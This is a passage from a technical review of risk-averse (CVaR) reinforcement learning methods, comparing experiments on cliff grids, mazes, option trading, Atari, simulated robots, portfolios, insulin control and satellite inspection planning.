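This problem can affect all four studies, because their agents learn from episodes they generate with their current policies. A softmax policy never rules out an action completely, but data on actions it rarely takes can become very scarce. If the probability of going right at the fork drops to 1%, the agent attempts the crossing about once in 100 visits and falls about once in 500. CDPG still needs the return distribution for going right to calculate its gradient. It starts from its previous estimate, so it doesn't have to relearn that distribution, but any errors in the estimate remain until the agent tries the crossing again.

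The sampling-based CVaR gradient is also biased toward learning from bad episodes. It ignores episodes with returns above the VaR, so the agent learns nothing directly from a safe crossing, while an unusually bad one makes it less likely to repeat the actions it took. Two agents with the same data near the cliff could therefore learn different amounts from it if they use different values of α.

The rover avoids most of this because its noise never decreases, so even a cautious rover sometimes lands near the edge. Coache and Jaimungal also simulate many possible next steps from every state the rover visits, which gives good estimates of the one-step risk there. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. It also requires a simulator that can restart from any state, since a real rover could not repeat a step near a cliff hundreds of times.

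An agent can instead learn about one policy while following another. Stanko and Macek's agent made random moves half of the time, and Muni and colleagues' agent started episodes in random cells, so both gathered data in places that their final policies avoid. This leads to more falls during training, which do no harm in a simulation. None of the objectives in these experiments limits those falls, because they apply to the returns of the policy being learned, not to the total damage done while learning it.

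When the safe path is correct, an agent that takes it for lack of data looks the same as one that takes it because of its objective. The safe path is correct at α = 0.1 on the three-by-three cliff, and at any α below 1 on a grid where the two paths have equal mean returns, so these tests can't detect excessive caution. A run at α = 0.7 on the three-by-three cliff would detect it, because a static CVaR agent should still take the short path there.

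## Tests outside the cliff grid

On the three-by-three cliff grid, a person can work out the best path by hand, and falls happen often enough for an agent to learn how likely they are. In most other tasks, nobody knows the best policy, a dangerous event may occur in only one episode out of a hundred, and conditions can change between training and use.

### Several gambles in a row

Lim and Malik start with a task for which they know the best stationary policy. An agent makes three decisions in a row, with γ = 0.9. Each time, it chooses between a gamble, whose reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steadier option with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Its choices don't affect the options it faces later.

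The best stationary policy gambles every time if α is above about 0.63 and never gambles if α is below about 0.62. But in the last state, an agent that ignores earlier rewards should gamble only if α is above about 0.83. Three gambles carry less risk relative to their mean advantage than one does, because their good and bad results partly cancel. Going from one gamble to three raises the mean advantage from 0.2 to 0.54, a factor of 2.71, but raises the extra standard deviation only from 0.6 to 0.94, a factor of 1.57.

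Markov action selection evaluates the last decision on its own, so it is too risk-averse between those levels. At α = 0.7, the CVaR, calculated with the formula for a normal distribution, is 1.93 for always gambling and 1.86 for never gambling. In the last state alone, it is 0.50 for the gamble and 0.60 for the steadier option. The rule therefore selects the steadier option there, and then in the two earlier states. It fails here over a wider range of α than on the three-by-three cliff, regardless of the initial estimates.

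Lim and Malik's algorithm, which tracks a threshold, achieved a higher CVaR than Markov action selection at every level they tested, from about 0.5 to 0.9. Near both ends of that range, an exact version of Markov action selection would find the best stationary policy, so the gap there must have another cause. The threshold lets the agent respond to rewards already received, which no stationary policy can do. Learning errors may also contribute.

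### Option trading and a video game

In Lim and Malik's second test, the agent holds an American put option, which gives it the right to sell a stock at its initial price at any time within 100 trading days. Exercising the option pays only if the stock has fallen below that price. Each day the agent either waits and earns nothing or exercises the option and ends the episode.

The prices come from ten large companies in the Dow Jones index. Lim and Malik fitted a standard model of random price movements to data from 2005 to 2015 and trained policies on simulated prices. They then tested them on 1,000 simulated episodes and on ten episodes of real prices from 2016 to 2019. They trained three policies for each stock and risk level and averaged the results.

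Their algorithm achieved a better CVaR than Markov action selection on both simulated and real prices. The gap was largest at low α, where the risk-neutral agent did badly. The result on real prices is encouraging because the price model was only approximate and the test years were new, whereas the cliff experiments used the same slip probabilities for training and testing. But each stock had only ten real episodes, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 depends on a single episode. Averaging over ten stocks helps less than it seems to, because large stocks often move together.

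Waiting earns nothing, so the agent collects no reward before its final decision. With γ = 0.999, its threshold rises by only about 10% over the 100 days. Past rewards therefore explain little of the advantage over Markov action selection, which probably comes from judging every decision against a target set at the start instead of looking at a new worst fraction of outcomes each day.

The third test is the Atari game Asterix, where nobody knows the best policy for CVaR. Lim and Malik compared their algorithm with Markov action selection and a risk-neutral agent. They trained each for 30 million steps with three random seeds, α = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, then ran every learned policy for 100 episodes. Their algorithm's returns were more concentrated than those of the other two, and its CVaR was better overall. Markov action selection had more concentrated returns than the risk-neutral agent, but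 a worse mean and a worse CVaR.

On a cliff grid, a rule that is too cautious usually gives up some mean return for a better tail. In Asterix, Markov action selection did worse on both. The test doesn't show how much of this comes from the rule's objective and how much from poor learning, and Lim and Malik note that longer training could change the outcome. They also point out that earlier Atari tests of risk-sensitive agents were hard to interpret because training time, exploration and learning rate affect the scores. Because of the discount, a reward 69 steps into the game counts half as much as an immediate one, so the test mostly measures how the agents play the opening.

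### An agent that stops trying

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used a maze that poses a choice much like the one on the cliff. The Guarded Maze measures 8 by 8, and reaching the target earns 16 points. Each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points, so the average penalty for crossing is 6.4 points. A longer route avoids the zone. It has a lower mean return than the short route but a better CVaR at α = 0.05, the level used in the experiment.

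| Agent | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and acting | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The risk-neutral agents take the short route, and the tail of their returns is as expected. The worst 5% of episodes are the quarter of guard encounters with the largest penalties. With exponentially distributed penalties, the average in this quarter is about 76 points, which gives a CVaR of about −66.

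A return of −32 means the agent incurred the full step penalty without reaching the target or meeting the guard. The plain CVaR policy gradient got this return in essentially every episode, as did the distributional agent that used CVaR in both training and acting. The agent that used CVaR only when acting did even worse in the tail. Its learned distributions described the risk-neutral policy rather than the one it was following. Greenberg and colleagues found its behaviour noisy and apparently meaningless.

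The strongly risk-averse agent on Marthe and colleagues' cliff also stopped seeking its goal, but there staying put was the best policy for its objective. In the Guarded Maze, not seeking the goal is a failure of learning. Greenberg and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, lowers mean return by 2 points compared with the risk-neutral policy gradient and improves the CVaR by 56, so the maze does have the kind of trade-off found on the cliff.

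### Why the gradient ignores success

Greenberg and colleagues collected 400 episodes for each update. The CVaR policy gradient uses only returns below the VaR, so at α = 0.05 at most the 20 worst episodes could affect the policy.

Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The agent soon learned to avoid the short route because of the guard. By about the fifteenth update, its random moves led it to the target by the long route in up to half of its episodes. None of these episodes was among the worst 20, so the agent never learned to repeat them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

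In most batches after about the tenth update, all of the worst 20 episodes returned exactly −32. The VaR was then −32 as well, no return was below it, and the gradient was zero. In general, the gradient vanishes whenever a fraction w of episodes, larger than α, share the same lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

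n × exp(−2N(w − α)²)

With w = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, an agent has less than one chance in ten million of escaping within a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the VaR estimate is more accurate. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help either, since that policy favours the short route.

The three-by-three cliff cannot produce this failure if episodes have no time limit. An agent that wanders there receives a reward of −10 for every step, so its bad episodes have different returns and the gradient can push the policy towards the shorter ones. The Guarded Maze caps the penalty at 32, so all failed episodes have the same return. A time limit can have the same effect.

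Greenberg and colleagues argue that distributional agents have similar problems. The mechanism must be somewhat different, because quantile regression updates its estimates after every transition, including those in successful episodes. But an agent with α = 0.05 compares actions by their lowest quantiles, and these estimates rise slowly. At quantile level 0.025, a target above the estimate moves it 39 times less than a target below it. A success therefore has little effect on these estimates until successes have become very reliable.

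### Changing which episodes the agent sees

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule for the risk level, which starts at 1 and falls steadily until it reaches α after 80% of training, so at the beginning the agent learns from all its episodes, including successful ones. Used alone, the schedule leads to the short route, because the agent starts out risk-neutral and has stopped trying the long route by the time it becomes cautious.

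The second part of CeSoR changes the conditions of the training episodes. In the maze, it raises the probability of a guard and the size of the payment until the training episodes resemble the worst 5% of normal ones, and it reweights the episodes to correct for the change. Training then includes successful episodes under bad conditions, which the agent needs to discover the long route. Without the schedule, the altered sampling fails in the same way as the plain gradient.

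Sampling matters more when the danger is rare. In a driving test with α = 0.01, the agent followed another car for 30 seconds, and the other car braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other agents and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent.

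In another test, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, and demand surges in about one episode out of 72. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% below that of the risk-neutral agent and 17% below that of the plain CVaR gradient. Its mean cost was only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's. CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more during a surge, while the plain gradient always kept eight. The three-by-three cliff is a poor test of how a method handles events this rare, because its slip probability is 0.2.

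The method needs a simulator or some other way to control the training conditions. A robot that learns on real streets, for example, can't control when the car in front brakes.

### Borrowing from a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that a cautious agent often needs to behave differently in only a few states. A driver on an empty road can drive normally. Their policy is a mixture:

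π(a | x) = w(x) π′(a | x) + (1 − w(x)) πⁿ(a | x)

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(x) depends on the state. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w, while πⁿ can learn from every episode. The risk-neutral part also leads the agent to the goal early in training, so fewer episodes share the same lowest return.

On a 6 × 6 version of the maze, where one cell on the short route gives a very noisy reward, the plain CVaR gradient failed but the mixture learned the long route. The weight on the adjustable policy was high only near the start, where the routes divide. Luo and colleagues supplied the best risk-neutral policy in advance, which made this test easier.

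In the other tests, the agent had to learn the risk-neutral part too. Two of them use simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that earn reward for moving away from the starting point in either direction. Past a certain point on one side, the reward becomes noisy. At α = 0.2, agents trained with the plain CVaR gradient stayed near the start, while those trained with the mixture moved away from the noisy side. The noise has a mean of zero, so avoiding it doesn't lower the expected return, much as caution doesn't on Cen and colleagues' cliff.

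The three-by-three cliff would have made this method look better than it is, because the risk-neutral and cautious policies differ there in only one cell, the fork. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tasks where caution is needed almost everywhere.

Luo and colleagues also tested Markov action selection and Lim and Malik's algorithm. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with extra noise on the right half of the ground, neither learned a reasonable policy at α = 0.1 in two million steps. Neither worked well on the simulated robots. These results conflict with Lim and Malik's reported success on their own tasks. Luo and colleagues had to adapt both algorithms to continuous actions for the robots, which could explain part of the failure there, but LunarLander needed no such change. Lim and Malik's advantage over Markov action selection is therefore well supported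 on short tasks, but not in general.

### Adding a quantile term

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, keep the CVaR objective but estimate its gradient in two ways. CVaR is the average of the VaRs up to level α, so a weighted sum of the CVaR and that average equals the CVaR. The VaR at a given level satisfies an equation that links each state to the next, so an agent can learn it from every transition in every episode, whereas the CVaR term uses only the worst episodes. Averaging over the levels keeps the outcomes beyond any single VaR in the objective.

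Luo and Delage updated the policy after every 20 episodes and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. In the noisy maze at α = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient failed again, while their method quickly settled on the long route. In LunarLander at α = 0.2, only their method landed on the quiet side nearly every time, and it had the highest CVaR. The mixture policy did only slightly better than the plain gradient there.

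Luo and Delage also test return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues that counts rewards only until their total reaches a target. Without discounting, the capped reward at each step equals the reduction in the shortfall, which is the per-step reward Muni and colleagues use. Return capping reached high returns in the maze, but with some seeds it did not find the long route, even though Luo and Delage gave it the correct target. An agent can therefore settle on the wrong route even when it has a useful reward at every step.

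The theory behind the quantile term has a gap similar to the one in Lim and Malik's. The best policy satisfies the condition that the updates are designed to meet, but nobody has proved that updates from an arbitrary starting point reach it. Luo and Delage also restrict the search to policies that ignore past rewards, so their method cannot find a plan that depends on a budget.

### When the target is an estimate

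Ávila Pires and colleagues turned their method for tracking a stock into a neural-network agent, DηN, which adds the stock to the inputs of QR-DQN. One of their 4 × 4 grids has a safe goal with a reward of 1 and a risky goal with a reward of 3. To reach the risky goal, the agent must enter a cell that gives a reward of −2 with probability ½. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes at every risk level. Each trained agent used one network for all the levels, with a different initial stock for each level.

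At low α, the agents mostly went to the safe goal, and they chose the risky one more often as α increased. With γ = 0.997, the safe goal returns 0.994, and the risky one returns 0.988 or 2.982 with equal probability. The safe goal is better for any α up to about 0.5, but only by 0.006, so an agent with slightly wrong estimates could easily choose the wrong goal, though it would lose almost nothing.

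Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is a poor result at any risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to the initial stock, which the agent chooses by a search that uses its own estimates of the return distributions. If those estimates are too optimistic, every action seems certain to meet the target, so the agent has no preference among them and moves at random. As it wanders, discounting widens the gap to the target until no remaining reward can close it. A planner with exact distributions never has this problem, so experiments with a known model, such as those on the time-limited cliff, could not have exposed it.

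A related grid shows the effect of past rewards more clearly. The agent is extremely risk-seeking and aims for the best possible total, which requires three successful gambles in a row. An agent that always gambled would end with nothing 12.5% of the time, but the trained agent did so only about 3% of the time. After a failed first gamble, it could no longer reach its target, so all actions had equal value under its objective and it chose among them at random, which often led it to a certain reward. Its behavior did depend on past rewards, but it ended with nothing less often because of random tie-breaking rather than caution.

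The paper's larger test uses the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could achieve different target scores depending on its initial stock. This shows that a network can combine a stock with images from a game. The experiment doesn't test CVaR, because the agent's objective was to get close to the target score.

### New data in 2026

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares several risk measures for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, using mazes for a simulated four-legged robot. On one maze, using CVaR in place of the mean raised the success rate from 38% to 54%. The standard deviations over five seeds were 7 and 16 points, so the difference is about two standard errors. The paper's own measure, which reweights the whole distribution, did better than CVaR on both mazes tested. According to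 the paper, CVaR can become too conservative.

The success rate measures average performance, not the tail. With exact return distributions, maximising CVaR cannot give a higher mean than maximising the mean. When the distributions are estimated from limited data, some estimates are too high. Risk aversion can then improve average performance by making the agent less likely to act on them.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested agents on conditions that changed over time. Their agents managed a portfolio of ten large US stocks and a fund-like asset representing the rest of the market, and could bet against a stock as well as buy it. The researchers trained the agents on data from 2013 to 2019, chose between settings using data from 2020, and ran the final test on data from 2021 to 2023. The table shows the total return, the largest fall from a peak (the drawdown), and the Sharpe ratio, which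 divides the mean return by its standard deviation.

| Agent | Total return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, β = −0.10 | 46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| Entropic, β = −0.05 | 24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| Entropic method, β = 0 (risk-neutral) | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| Distributional, CVaR | 47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

In the 2020 results, the entropic agent with β = −0.01 did best among the entropic agents. The distributional CVaR agent beat it on all three measures, which Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge. They present their own method as a simpler alternative with an adjustable risk level. All the risk-averse entropic agents made money, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones lost between 50% and 90%. Risk aversion helped mainly by keeping the agents from taking very large positions. Drawdowns can exceed 100% because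 of those positions and a drawdown formula that doesn't compound returns.

Two rows combine a positive total return with a negative Sharpe ratio. A single series of returns cannot produce both with the risk-free rate of zero used here, because returns that are negative on average cannot compound to a gain. The entries may be averages over the five training seeds, in which one very good run can outweigh several poor ones. The ranking of the entropic agents is therefore uncertain.

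The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk measure, because the two methods also differ in how they estimate values. The CVaR agent's setting of 0.9 means mild risk aversion if it is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged, and strong risk aversion if it is a confidence level. All the agents also faced the same three years of prices, so extra training seeds show how much the learned policies vary, but not how the results would change with different prices.

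The same study includes a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent controls the patient's insulin but observes only the current blood glucose, so it can't see when the patient eats. On a cliff grid, the agent always knows which cell it is in and never has to guard against something it can't observe. In the example shown, a risk-neutral agent drove the patient's glucose to a fatal low, while the risk-averse entropic agent kept it stable. The two agents used different learning algorithms, so the example doesn't show that the objective alone made the difference.

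### Inspecting satellites

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) used learned quantiles with a different objective. A spacecraft starts at one of five objects in orbit and has 25 days to inspect as many of the others as it can reach. A normal inspection earns between 1 and 4 points. At any given time, some targets are risky, and inspecting one earns an extra 2.5 points if it succeeds but loses 8 points if it fails, which happens with probability 0.15. On average, a risky inspection always earns more than a normal one of the same target.

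The agent is a QR-DQN with 200 quantiles per action. It chooses the target with the highest value of

mean − λ × variance

and uses the same score in training. Like Markov action selection, it applies the score separately in each state, so it has no guarantee of optimising the mean and variance of the whole mission. Abdin tested it on 4,000 missions, with three training seeds for each λ.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | VaR, α = 0.1 | Probability of a negative return |
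|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent halved the variance of the return and lowered the mean by about a quarter. Its mean return was lower than that of choosing targets at random, but it ended with a loss much less often.

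Because there were only five objects, Abdin could check every possible order of visits and compute the highest mean for each level of variance. The learned policies reached 94% to 96% of that mean. They also had fewer losses than the optimal policies with about the same variance. The most cautious agent had a loss rate of 7.5%, compared with 11.6% for the corresponding optimal policy.

This is possible because the two calculations use different variances. The exact calculation minimises the variance over all missions together, and each mission has different targets. A policy can reduce that variance by earning less on missions with unusually valuable targets, which does nothing to prevent losses. The learned agent uses the variance of the remaining return in its current mission, most of which comes from risky inspections. On a cliff grid with a fixed start, every episode poses the same problem,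 so this difference does not arise.

The exact calculation covers policies that choose actions based on the spacecraft's observations, which don't include the points it has already earned. An agent that also tracked those points could take more or fewer risks after a good start, and might do better than the computed optimum.
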